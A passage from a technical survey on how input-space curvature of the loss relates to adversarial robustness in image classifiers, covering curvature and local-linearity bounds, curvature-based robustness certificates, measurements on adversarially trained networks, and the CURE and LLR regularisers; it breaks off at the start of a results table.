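With the slope and c fixed, higher curvature brings the nearest adversarial example closer. When the curvature is large, the bounds are closest together, the slope hardly matters, and the distance approaches √(2c/ν), so reducing the curvature to a quarter doubles the distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.90 after fine-tuning a network on adversarial examples. That value would narrow even the widest range in the table to between 1.00 and 1.11.

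These are Euclidean distances, while most attacks have an ℓ∞ budget. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, so a Euclidean bound has to reach 1.74 to rule out every attack within that budget.

### Two ways to misread the bound

The distance can be small even when curvature is low. If ν is close to 0 and ‖g‖ is 10, the distance is c/‖g‖ = 0.1. A plot of this surface would show a smooth tilted plane, but the adversarial example is closer than in the most curved case in the table.

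A small gradient does not guarantee a large distance either. With ‖g‖ = 0.01 and ν = 100, the lower bound is 0.14. Because the surface is almost level at the image, a straight-line prediction from the gradient would put the adversarial example at a distance of 100, about 700 times the bound. For this reason, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that training a network to have small gradients may give a false sense of robustness.

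According to *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026), a published flatness-based certificate omitted the slope term and gave a safe radius of 0.0299, although a perturbation of size 0.01 violated its guarantee.

Even with both quantities included, the formula can fail badly because real losses aren't quadratic. For example, suppose a linear classifier's logit margin falls by 1 for every unit of distance towards the decision boundary. The cross-entropy loss at margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so for an image 5 units from the boundary, the loss and the slope are both about 0.0067 and the curvature is 0.0066. The formula then gives a "lower bound" of 13.4 on the distance, which is actually 5. For an image 20 units from the boundary, it gives about 26,000.

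The error comes from the saturation that also causes gradient masking. The curvature of the loss reaches 0.25 only at the boundary, so a measurement at the image misses it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing gradients a finite distance apart instead of computing the exact Hessian at a point. This covers a wider neighbourhood but is still an estimate from samples.

### The local linearity bound

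Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, found a bound that needs no quadratic assumption. They compare the loss at each allowed point with the straight-line prediction from the gradient at x, and take the largest gap:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

This is the local linearity measure. For every perturbation δ within the budget,

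|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

The proof takes one line. Split the change in loss into the predicted part and the rest:

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = δ·∇ℓ(x) + [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)]

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the bracketed term is at most γ in size by definition.

The slope term is at most ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, the increase FGSM would achieve if the loss were linear. If ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + γ is less than c, no perturbation within the budget is adversarial. For L(a, b) = 2a + 5b² at the origin with a budget of 1, the slope term is 2 and γ is 5. Their sum, 7, equals the increase in L from the origin to the corner (1, 1).

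Because γ is a maximum over the whole budget, it reflects changes in slope that the Hessian at one point can miss. Suppose the loss along one input is 50 · max(0, a − 0.01), which ReLU units can produce. At a = 0 the gradient and the Hessian are both zero, so the quadratic formula gives an infinite distance to the nearest adversarial example. But at a = 0.03 the loss is 1, and so is γ for a budget of 0.03.

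However, a large γ does not prove that a network is vulnerable. The function 0.001 · sin(1000a) oscillates rapidly but stays within 0.001 of zero. At the origin, with a budget of 0.03, the slope term is 0.03 and γ is about 0.031, so the inequality allows a change of 0.061, about 60 times the largest possible change. γ is large here because the function stays nearly flat instead of continuing to rise at the slope it has at the origin.

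Computing γ is difficult in practice because it requires maximising over the same box of images that an attacker has to search. Qin and colleagues estimate it with 50 steps of PGD, maximising the local linearity gap instead of the loss. The guarantee requires a number at least as large as the true γ, but the search returns the largest gap it has found, which may be smaller. The search can also fail for the same reasons as an attack, so a small estimate of γ is only as reliable as the search that produced it. If saturation has reduced the gradients to zero, the search does not move and returns a γ of about zero, even if the decision boundary is close.

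A large γ can still show that the bound is useless. In networks trained against one or two PGD steps, Qin and colleagues found γ values around 10 on training images, far above 0.69, the cross-entropy loss at which a prediction can become wrong. With four or more steps, the values were around 0.1.

### "Too linear" logits and curved losses

The local linearity bound also helps to settle the disagreement with Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. Qin and colleagues note that, under some approximations, γ limits the slope term as well. The reason is simple for a loss that cannot be negative, such as cross-entropy. Suppose that δ raises the straight-line prediction by s. The opposite perturbation, −δ, lowers it by s. The true loss at x − δ is at least 0 and differs from the prediction by at most γ, so s is at most ℓ(x) + γ. Putting this into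 the bound gives

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ 2ℓ(x) + 2γ

provided that the opposite perturbation is also within the allowed range. If an image has a loss of 0.1 and a true γ of 0.1, its loss cannot exceed 0.4 anywhere in the budget, so no adversarial example exists, whatever the gradient.

Cross-entropy loss cannot be negative, so a loss that is nearly zero at an image cannot be both steep and straight throughout the perturbation budget, because it would fall below zero on one side. Logits have no lower bound, and Goodfellow and colleagues observed that they change almost linearly. A logit can be as steep as the weights allow. Steep, straight logits produce a loss that stays near zero around the image and turns upwards near the decision boundary, so the same network can be too linear in its logits and too curved in its loss. In a linear classifier whose margin changes by k per unit of distance, the curvature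 of the loss at the boundary is k²/4, which is 100 for k = 20.

In the quadratic bound, a steeper slope can cancel the benefit of lower curvature. With c = 1, a slope of 3 and no curvature give a distance of 0.33, while a slope of 1 and a curvature of 10 give at least 0.36. Comparing two networks by curvature alone could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

### Certificates that bound curvature over a region

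A robustness certificate is a distance within which a network's answer provably cannot change. The quadratic formula gives a certificate if we replace the curvature at x with K, an upper bound on the curvature at every input the attacker might reach. By Taylor's theorem, a perturbation of length α then raises the true loss by at most α‖g‖ + ½Kα². In the linear classifier above, the curvature of the loss never exceeds 0.25. Using this value for K, the formula certifies a distance of 2.3 for the image 5 units from the boundary, which is valid but smaller than the actual distance.

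Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, built a certificate on this idea. They bound the curvature of the logit gap f, the correct class's logit minus that of a chosen wrong class. This avoids saturation, because softmax plays no part in f. From the weights alone they compute a K such that every eigenvalue of the Hessian of f lies between −K and K, for all possible inputs. They then look for the point x′ that minimises

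½‖x′ − x‖² + η f(x′)

The first term has curvature 1 in every direction. As long as η is between −1/K and 1/K, the second term cannot have enough negative curvature to cancel this, so the whole expression is convex and gradient descent finds its true minimum. On the decision boundary, f is zero and the expression equals half the squared distance from x, so the minimum is at most half the squared distance from x to the boundary. Singla and Feizi search for the value of η that gives the best bound.

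If the final x′ lies on the boundary, it is provably the nearest point where the two classes tie, so the certificate is exact. After training with a penalty on the curvature bound, this happened for 44% of MNIST test images in a two-layer network, 23% in a three-layer one and 20% in a four-layer one. Without the penalty, it happened for at most 2.2%.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the search with a closed formula. For a wrong class with logit gap m, whose gradient at the image is g, the certified distance is

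(√(‖g‖² + 2Km) − ‖g‖) / K

and the smallest value over all wrong classes is the certificate. This is the lower bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues rearranged, with m in place of c and K in place of ν. What makes it a guarantee is that K is a proven bound, where ν was a measurement at one point.

They compute K layer by layer. Suppose that an inner function has slope at most L₁ and curvature at most K₁, and that the next layer has slope at most L₂ and curvature at most K₂. Their composition has curvature at most

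K₁L₂ + K₂L₁²

If every layer has a slope of 2 and a curvature of 1, this bound is 6 after two layers, 28 after three and 120 after four. With a slope of 1 instead, it is 2, 3 and 4. Some of their networks therefore use layers that cannot amplify input changes.

A bound on slope alone also certifies a safe distance, which is the logit gap divided by the gap's largest possible slope. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) surveys networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which is the largest slope anywhere. Entesari and colleagues prove that the curvature certificate guarantees a larger distance when K is small enough. For example, if the logit gap at an image is 1 and its slope never exceeds 2, the slope certificate is 0.5. If the slope at the image is only 1, the curvature certificate is 0.62 for K = 2, 0.5 for K = 4, and 0.36 for K = 10.

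Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, went one derivative further. They use the Hessian at the point itself and add a proven bound J on how fast the Hessian can change. Within a distance ε, the function then rises by at most

‖g‖ε + ½ max(λ, 0) ε² + ⅙ Jε³

where λ is the largest eigenvalue at the point. The last term covers whatever the local Hessian misses, and so turns a measurement at one point into part of a valid guarantee. The linear classifier shows how much each kind of information is worth when one applies it to the cross-entropy loss:

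| Information about the loss | Distance from the formula |
|---|---|
| Slope at most 1 everywhere | 0.69 |
| Slope at the image, curvature at most 0.25 everywhere | 2.3 |
| Slope and curvature at the image, Hessian changing at a rate of at most 0.096 | 3.4 |
| Slope and curvature at the image only | 13.4 (wrong) |
| True distance | 5 |

Applied to the logit gap instead, which is exactly linear here, all of these methods give 5.

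### What the certificates cost and how far they reach

The method of Singla and Feizi takes up to 600 gradient steps per image, 20 for each of up to 30 values of η. The closed formula needs one gradient for each wrong class, plus K computed once for each class pair. A slope certificate takes even less computation, because the slope bound is already known and one forward pass gives the logit gap.

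Curvature bounds are nearly useless for deep networks trained normally, so useful certificates depend largely on how the network is trained. Singla and Feizi certified normally trained sigmoid networks on MNIST, all with a clean accuracy of about 98.4%. The mean radius was 0.485 with two layers, 0.069 with three and 0.0045 with four. It fell mostly because the bounds became looser. CROWN, a certificate based on slopes, gave a mean radius of 0.195 for the same four-layer network, so the curvature certificate was at least 43 times too small on average. When Singla and Feizi penalized the curvature bound during training, the mean radii rose to between 0.85 and 1.08.

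Singla and Feizi also trained networks adversarially with the curvature penalty and certified them at a fixed Euclidean radius of 1.58. The certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly within that radius, was 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19% for two, three and four layers. The best other method they compared certified about 45% at each depth. But an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this radius covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 0.056, well below the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used to attack MNIST.

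The radii are smaller on CIFAR-10. A network of six fully connected layers from Entesari and colleagues had 62.1% clean accuracy and these certified accuracies:

| Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy | ℓ∞ budget that fits inside |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 52.09% | 0.65/255 |
| 72/255 | 40.8% | 1.3/255 |
| 108/255 | 29.17% | 1.9/255 |

The same architecture with standard training had 61.89% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy at every radius. Even the largest radius covers an ℓ∞ budget of less than two brightness steps, while attacks on CIFAR-10 are usually allowed eight. The certificates therefore guarantee robustness only against much weaker attackers than most robustness claims consider.

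Within that range, they can determine a network's robustness almost completely. Entesari and colleagues also derived attack certificates, which use the curvature bound to prove that an adversarial example exists within a given distance. For another six-layer network, at a radius of 36/255, the robustness certificates gave a lower bound of 47.16% on robust accuracy, and the attack certificates gave an upper bound of 49.74%. PGD lowered the upper bound to 48.46%, leaving a gap of 1.3 percentage points.

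Entesari and Fazlyab tested the newest method on a flight controller with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, but it has not been tried on images. With it, a verifier that splits the input region into pieces needed about 120,000 pieces instead of 908,000, and 109 seconds instead of 320, to compute the controller's possible outputs to within 0.01. At a tolerance of 0.001, the verifier still needed far fewer pieces but saved only 24 seconds out of 555. These experiments computed the full Hessian, which is easy with six inputs but much harder with the 3,072 inputs of a 32×32 color image.

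Architecture also limits where these curvature certificates apply. They require activation functions with a continuous gradient, so they do not apply directly to deep ReLU networks, whose gradients jump. Standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have unbounded slope. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

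The constants can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that a fast method for estimating slope bounds during training is not guaranteed to be sound, and uses a slower, sound method after training. Power iteration, the usual way to find a weight matrix's largest amplification, approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too small, and the resulting certificate may be false.

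Singla and Feizi compared their proven curvature bounds with the largest curvatures they could find at test images. The gap between the two grew considerably with depth in ordinary networks. The true maximum lies between them, so curvature could be low at every test image but much higher at points an attacker can reach.

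## Measurements of input curvature in standard and adversarially trained networks

If curvature brings adversarial examples closer, networks that resist attacks should have less curvature. Most tests of this compare an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. The Hessian at a single CIFAR-10 image has about 9.4 million entries (3,072 × 3,072), so researchers usually measure curvature without computing the whole matrix.

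### Curvature from two gradients

The Hessian describes how the gradient changes, so two gradients are enough to estimate its effect along a direction z:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

In the earlier example, L(a, b) = 2a + 5b², the gradient is (2, 0) at the origin and (2, 1) at the point (0, 0.1). Dividing the difference by 0.1 gives (0, 10), which is the second column of the Hessian. To find the direction of sharpest curvature, one starts with a random z, computes Hz, rescales the result to length 1 and uses it as the next z. Each round stretches z most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so z gradually turns towards it.

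The step size h affects the measured curvature of a ReLU network, though not of a quadratic function, because the gradient of the network's logits is constant within each linear piece and jumps at the edge. For the earlier example of 50 · max(0, a − 0.01), the curvature measured from a = 0 is 0 with h = 0.005, about 1,667 with h = 0.03 and 500 with h = 0.1. A very small step misses the bend, and a large one averages it over a longer distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore kept h finite. Curvature values measured with different step sizes are not comparable.

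Even with h close to zero, the loss of a ReLU network has some curvature, which comes from the softmax. With two classes, the only non-zero eigenvalue is

‖g‖² · p / (1 − p)

where g is the loss gradient and p the probability of the correct class. In this case the curvature at a point adds nothing to what the slope and the network's confidence already tell us.

### Eigenvalues before and after adversarial fine-tuning

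Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and fine-tuned them on adversarial examples. They used 20 passes through the data for CIFAR-10 and 10 for SVHN. They fine-tuned existing networks instead of training from scratch to isolate the effect of the adversarial examples. The examples came from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly estimates the nearest decision boundary with a linear approximation and steps towards it.

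They then computed the eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 random test images and averaged the sorted lists. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the few large eigenvalues on both data sets, and cross-sections through the images showed straighter decision boundaries.

Straighter logits would also explain why the average cosine between the gradient and the top eigenvector rose from 0.43 to 0.90 on CIFAR-10. If a two-class network has exactly linear logits, all the curvature of its loss comes from the softmax and lies along the gradient, so the cosine is 1. Bends in the logits add curvature in other directions.

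### The gap between weak and strong attacks

The same networks also differed in how much an attacker gained from taking more steps. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255:

| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

FGSM is the best possible attack on a linear loss, so extra steps help only if the loss is curved. The local linearity measure γ is the largest gap, within the attack budget, between the true loss and its linear approximation. FGSM moves to the point where the approximation is highest. The true loss there is at most γ below the approximation, and the true loss elsewhere is at most γ above it, so no attack within the budget can raise the loss by more than 2γ beyond what FGSM achieves. The fine-tuned network's accuracy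 was only 4.1 percentage points lower under 20-step PGD than under FGSM, compared with 37.8 for the original network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call it somewhat paradoxical that simple attacks work nearly as well as complex ones on the more robust network.

However, a small gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy can occur even when the loss is not linear, because both attacks may be failing for the same reason. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with defensive distillation, a defence that makes softmax gradients vanish. Its accuracy was 72.6% under FGSM and 72.3% under 30-step PGD, a gap of 0.3 points, but 0.0% under the C&W attack, which uses differences between logits. An adversarially trained network had a much larger gap, with 55.7% accuracy under FGSM and 39.6% under PGD, but kept 38.7% under C&W.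 A small gap is therefore informative only if an attack with a different loss gives a similar result.

### Local linearity and the number of training steps

Qin and colleagues measured γ directly while training five Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10. The networks differed in the number of PGD steps used to make their training examples. The robust accuracies below come from a strong attack that targets each wrong class in turn, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

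| PGD steps in training | γ on training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

Clean accuracy barely indicates that the first two networks have no robustness, whereas γ differs by a factor of about a hundred. With so few steps, a network can learn to defeat the training attack without becoming robust. But γ is much less informative about the networks for which training worked, where going from 4 steps to 16 raised robust accuracy by only 0.23 points.

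More than half of the test images were also vulnerable to attack despite a low γ. The bound ℓ(x + δ) ≤ 2ℓ(x) + 2γ implies that an image with a γ of 0.1 can be vulnerable only if its clean loss is above about 0.25, meaning the network gives the correct class a probability below 78% before the attack. If γ is as low on test images as on training images, most of the remaining failures must be such images.

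### Slope and curvature during training

Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, measured slope and curvature separately. Their slope is the ℓ₁ norm of the input gradient, and their curvature is the sum of the absolute values of the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues. These are averages over CIFAR-10 test images at the end of training:

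| Training | Slope | Curvature | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 276.0 | 17.22 | 0.0% |
| On FGSM examples with added noise | 48.0 | 0.230 | 34.2% |
| On 10-step PGD examples | 30.9 | 0.117 | 40.4% |

Compared with standard training, PGD training cut the slope by a factor of 9 and the curvature by a factor of almost 150. For pixel values from 0 to 1 and an attack budget of 8/255, the average slope in the PGD-trained network can raise the loss by up to 0.97, and the measured curvature adds at most 0.18. Most of the remaining vulnerability appears to come from slope, so the loss surface could look smooth in a plot and still rise enough to change the network's prediction.

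The 150-fold figure should be treated with some caution because these are ReLU networks and the Hessian was computed at a point. By the two-class formula, a ninefold drop in slope would by itself reduce the curvature about 80-fold if confidence stayed the same. Li and Spratling acknowledge the problem with ReLU units and checked their measure in two ways. They compared it with the cosine between the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point, and they replaced the ReLU units with softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of the same function. All three measures followed the same trend during adversarial training, which is good evidence of the direction of change but weaker evidence of its size.

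In Li and Spratling's adversarial training runs, curvature increased as training went on, and the training attacks became less effective. They defined effectiveness as the rise in loss from an attack divided by the rise from 50-step PGD on the same images. After the first cut in the learning rate, the slopes on training and test images also diverged. The PGD-trained network's robust accuracy peaked at 46.5% and fell to 40.4% by the end of training, a decline known as robust overfitting.

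One experiment tested whether weak training attacks cause curvature to grow. Strong perturbations from 20-step PGD were weakened, either by shrinking them or by reversing the sign of some pixel changes, and a robust network was then trained on the weakened examples for one pass through the data. The weaker the examples, the higher the network's curvature afterwards. Higher curvature also made FGSM and PGD less effective, especially FGSM. High curvature and weak attacks can therefore reinforce each other during training.

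### Surfaces in input space and weight space

In 2018, Yu and colleagues examined whether robustness is reflected in the loss surface in input space, weight space or both. They compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same ResNet design and about 90% accuracy on clean images. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the network with standard training had 0.0% robust accuracy and the adversarially trained network had 44.71%. Both loss surfaces were wide and flat in weight space, with no obvious difference. In input space, the standard network's surface had a narrow, sharp valley around the image, while the robust network's surface was much flatter.

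This comparison was made by eye on a single pair of networks, and the weight-space plots show the loss on clean images. Stutz and colleagues measured the robust loss instead and found that flatness in weight space goes with robustness. The result for the clean loss may also not hold for other networks. Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32, a vision transformer trained to match images with text, on ImageNet. The largest eigenvalue of the weight-space Hessian was 45% lower after TeCoA, an adversarial method, than after WiSE-FT, which uses no adversarial examples and left 0% robust accuracy. (The eigenvalues in their table and text differ by a factor of ten, but the ratio is the same.) Raw weight-space eigenvalues depend on the scale of the weights, so this result is not conclusive either.

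Yu and colleagues also proposed using the average size of the logit margin's gradient entries and Hessian eigenvalues as an indicator of robustness. On 100 MNIST images, the gradient's ℓ₁ norm was about 500 for a standard network and 50 for an adversarially trained one. The Hessian's norm differed much less, at 1.26 for the standard network and 0.53 for the adversarially trained one. The margin leaves out the softmax, which may be why its curvature fell much less than the curvature of the loss in Li and Spratling's networks.

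Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes this indicator 100 times larger without changing a single answer. The group's 2019 paper therefore used a different score,

ψ(x) = 1 / max over allowed δ of D(P(x), P(x + δ))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To remove the effect of scale, Yu and colleagues replaced the softmax: they divided the logits by the largest absolute value among them, added 1 to each and rescaled the results to sum to 1. For an undefended network, multiplying or dividing the final layer by 100 then moved ψ only between 57.9 and 59.5. With the ordinary softmax it moved between 0.012 and 1,678.

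They tested ψ on 15 networks: five architectures, each trained three ways. Within every architecture, ψ ranked the networks in the same order as accuracy under C&W. The distilled CIFAR-10 network scored 60.5, close to an undefended network's 58.3, although it had looked highly robust under PGD.

ψ ranked models less reliably across architectures, although the paper presents it as a uniform measure for different models. The adversarially trained ConvNet had a ψ of 182.6, against 162.7 for the adversarially trained ResNet-18, but its accuracy under C&W was lower, at 38.7% against 43.1%. Computing ψ also requires gradient ascent to find a maximum over the allowed perturbations. This is an attack with a different loss, so ψ isn't really an alternative to attacking the network, and if the search fails, ψ will be too high.

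### Flat with respect to which loss?

A network's loss surface can also be flat for one loss and not for another. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a network's answer. An attacker can change such a map without changing the answer. The paper's explanation loss is the squared distance between an image's map and a target map that the attacker chooses.

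Chen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable weight on robustness. Raising this weight from 0 to 10 increased robust accuracy from 0% to 34.87%. The explanation loss remaining after an attack also rose, from 6.2 to 11.6 (in units of 10⁻⁷), which suggests more robust explanations. But plots of the explanation loss looked no flatter. When they trained networks to flatten the explanation loss surface, the explanations became less robust and classification robustness did not change.

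Their measure makes the first result hard to interpret, because the loss before the attack also rose, from 10.4 to 18.6. The attack removed about 40% of that loss at one end of the range and 38% at the other, so by that standard the explanations hardly became more robust. Their plots also follow random noise directions, which would hide steep adversarial ones. Still, a plot of classification loss clearly can't be used to judge how stable a network's other outputs are.

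### Larger networks and vision transformers

The slope result holds on ImageNet. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compares standard and adversarially trained versions of three networks on 10,000 images. The average ℓ₁ norm of the gradient was 3,013 for the standard ResNet-50 and 57 for the adversarially trained one. The corresponding norms were 3,892 and 37 for Swin-B and 2,408 and 34 for Swin-L, both of which are vision transformers. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255, every standard version had 0% accuracy, while the adversarially trained versions reached 35.0% for ResNet-50, 56.2% for Swin-B and 59.6% for Swin-L.

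An individual image can have a small gradient and still be vulnerable to attack. A 10-step PGD attack on the standard ResNet-50 failed on about 25 images (0.25%). The average gradient norm on those images was 0.030, about 100,000 times smaller than on the rest. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0.00%, so PGD probably failed on these images because of gradient masking.

For current standard networks, measurements at a single point describe a very small region. An image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, which other components can classify. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) studied seven encoders, including four vision transformers. They moved 1,000 ImageNet images along random directions and recorded how far each image moved before the change in its embedding differed from the linear prediction by more than 10%. The median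 distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 brightness steps, depending on the encoder. An attack with a budget of 4/255 goes at least 13 times further.

The prediction failed at even smaller changes along the direction to which the encoder is most sensitive. In four encoders, it failed at or below the smallest change tested, 0.0066 of a step. But the embedding then moved less than predicted, so strong nonlinearity can make a large perturbation less damaging than the gradient suggests. These measurements concern embeddings, so they don't give the curvature of a classification loss, but they show why a gradient or Hessian at the image poorly describes the whole range of changes an attacker can make.

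Another kind of curvature also distinguishes adversarial robustness from other kinds of robustness. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measures how sharply a network's internal representation turns from one video frame to the next. Adversarial training greatly reduced this curvature in ResNet-50, while training for robustness to shifted images reduced it only slightly. Three of the networks that perform best on corrupted images showed no reduction. However, an adversarially trained AlexNet also showed little reduction relative to the curvature of the input video.

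### Why comparisons cannot isolate curvature

Adversarial training changes the slope, the curvature, the direction of the gradient, the network's confidence and its clean accuracy together, and any of these could account for the difference in robustness. Some of the drop in curvature could come from smaller logits. Dividing all the logits by ten doesn't change any predicted class, but near the decision boundary of a linear two-class model it cuts the slope of the loss tenfold and the curvature a hundredfold. Li and Spratling's networks show a similar pattern, with a ninefold drop in slope and a 150-fold drop in curvature. Their AutoAttack results rule out smaller logits as the whole explanation, which the geometric measurements alone could not do.

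Curvature poorly predicts which adversarially trained networks are most robust, which is evidence against it being the main cause. Two of the networks in Li and Spratling's comparison had the same final curvature, 0.018, but robust accuracies of 39.3% and 49.7%. The first was trained on FGSM examples with a curvature penalty, and the second on PGD examples with a penalty on changes in the logits and with averaged weights. The second network's slope was lower, 13.9 against 18.9, which may explain part of the difference.

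Too little curvature can also reduce robustness. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varied the curvature of the activation function in a ResNet-18. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and lower outside that range. With too little curvature, the units become nearly linear and the network can no longer represent the classes well.

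Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recognised that their comparison did not show whether the smoother loss was the main effect of adversarial training or a by-product of something else, so they then trained networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples.

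## Training experiments that smooth the loss around inputs

Experiments that lower curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples, can show more than comparisons of finished networks. If robustness stays at zero afterwards, low curvature is only a by-product. If robustness rises, the cause is either the lower curvature or something else the intervention changed. Since 2018 researchers have tried penalties on curvature, slope and both, as well as activation functions that bend more or less sharply.

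### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues named their method CURE, for curvature regularisation. Their starting point was the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian H, which is small only if every eigenvalue is small. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z with independent standard normal entries, so there is no need to compute the eigenvalues. But every z costs another gradient, and a random z is nearly perpendicular to the few directions of high curvature. They therefore used one z per image, based on the sign of the loss gradient, which tends to point towards high curvature:

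z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖

Each training step then works as follows:

1. Compute the loss gradient at the clean image x, and from it z.
2. Move a distance h along z and compute the gradient again.
3. Add the penalty ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖², times a fixed coefficient, to the ordinary loss on the clean image, and update the weights.

The shifted image in step 2 is what a small FGSM step would produce. The objective uses the gradient of the loss at this image, but not the loss itself.

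The function L(a, b) = 2a + 5b² shows what the penalty measures. At the point (0, 0.1), the gradient is (2, 1), so z is (0.71, 0.71). A step of h = 0.1 along z changes the gradient to (2, 1.71), and the penalty is 0.5. At the origin, the gradient is (2, 0) and z points along a, where the surface is straight, so the penalty is zero despite the curvature of 10 along b. To check that this did not happen on a large scale, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also estimated the full sum of squared eigenvalues from 100 random vectors per image, and found that it fell during training too.

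They fine-tuned ordinary networks with this penalty for 20 passes through the data, raising the step length h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. A step of length 1.5, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by 0.027. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about 7 brightness levels, close to the attack budget of 8. The paper gives the range as 0 to 255, which would make the change only 1/37 of a level, so the scale on which CURE smooths the loss is uncertain.

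These are the CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Network and accuracy | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10, robust | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE reached 83% of adversarial training's robust accuracy on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. It needs two gradient computations per step, while strong adversarial training needs around ten.

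Vanishing gradients would also satisfy the penalty, and they would make PGD fail without making the network robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore attacked the Wide-ResNet with SPSA, which uses only loss values at nearby points and no gradients from the network. Accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA and 41.1% under PGD with 40 or 100 steps. If the gradients had been misleading, one would expect SPSA to reduce accuracy more than PGD did. This check is not decisive, because a gradient-free attack may be weak in 3,072 dimensions. But Qin and colleagues later attacked a published CURE network through its logits, targeting each wrong class in turn, and it kept 37.57% accuracy, so most of the robustness was real.

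Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that lower curvature is a driving effect of adversarial training and "not a mere by-product". They suggested that CURE still fell short of adversarial training because of effects of higher order than curvature and poorly chosen values for h and the penalty's coefficient. The poorly chosen values probably explain part of the gap. Under the same logit attack, the published adversarially trained network was 7.0 percentage points ahead of the published CURE network. When Qin and colleagues retrained networks with both methods, using a smooth activation function and a different learning-rate schedule, the gap was 3.4 points.

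### Penalising departures from a straight line

CURE compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at one other point. The local linearity regulariser, or LLR, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2019, covers the whole budget. It minimises the average of

ℓ(x) + λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·|δ·∇ℓ(x)|

where γ is the local linearity measure, δ is the perturbation at which the straight-line prediction fails worst, and λ and μ are fixed coefficients. The two penalties come from the two terms of the local linearity bound, so one limits bending and the other slope. Finding δ takes a gradient search much like PGD, except that it maximises the gap from the straight line instead of the loss. LLR is therefore a less clean test than CURE of whether robustness can arise without an attack in the training loop.

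On ImageNet, LLR used two search steps, while the adversarial training it was compared with used 30. LLR training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processor cores. Later adversarial training on ImageNet has worked with three steps, so the saving depends on the baseline. On CIFAR-10, LLR used 10 or 15 steps.

Qin and colleagues compared LLR with CURE, adversarial training and its adjustable variant TRADES on CIFAR-10, using a Wide-ResNet-28-8 and perturbations of up to 8/255. Their weak attack was PGD with 20 steps. Their strong attack took 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points and maximised a difference between logits. Their very strong attack did this separately for every wrong class.

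| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack | Very strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
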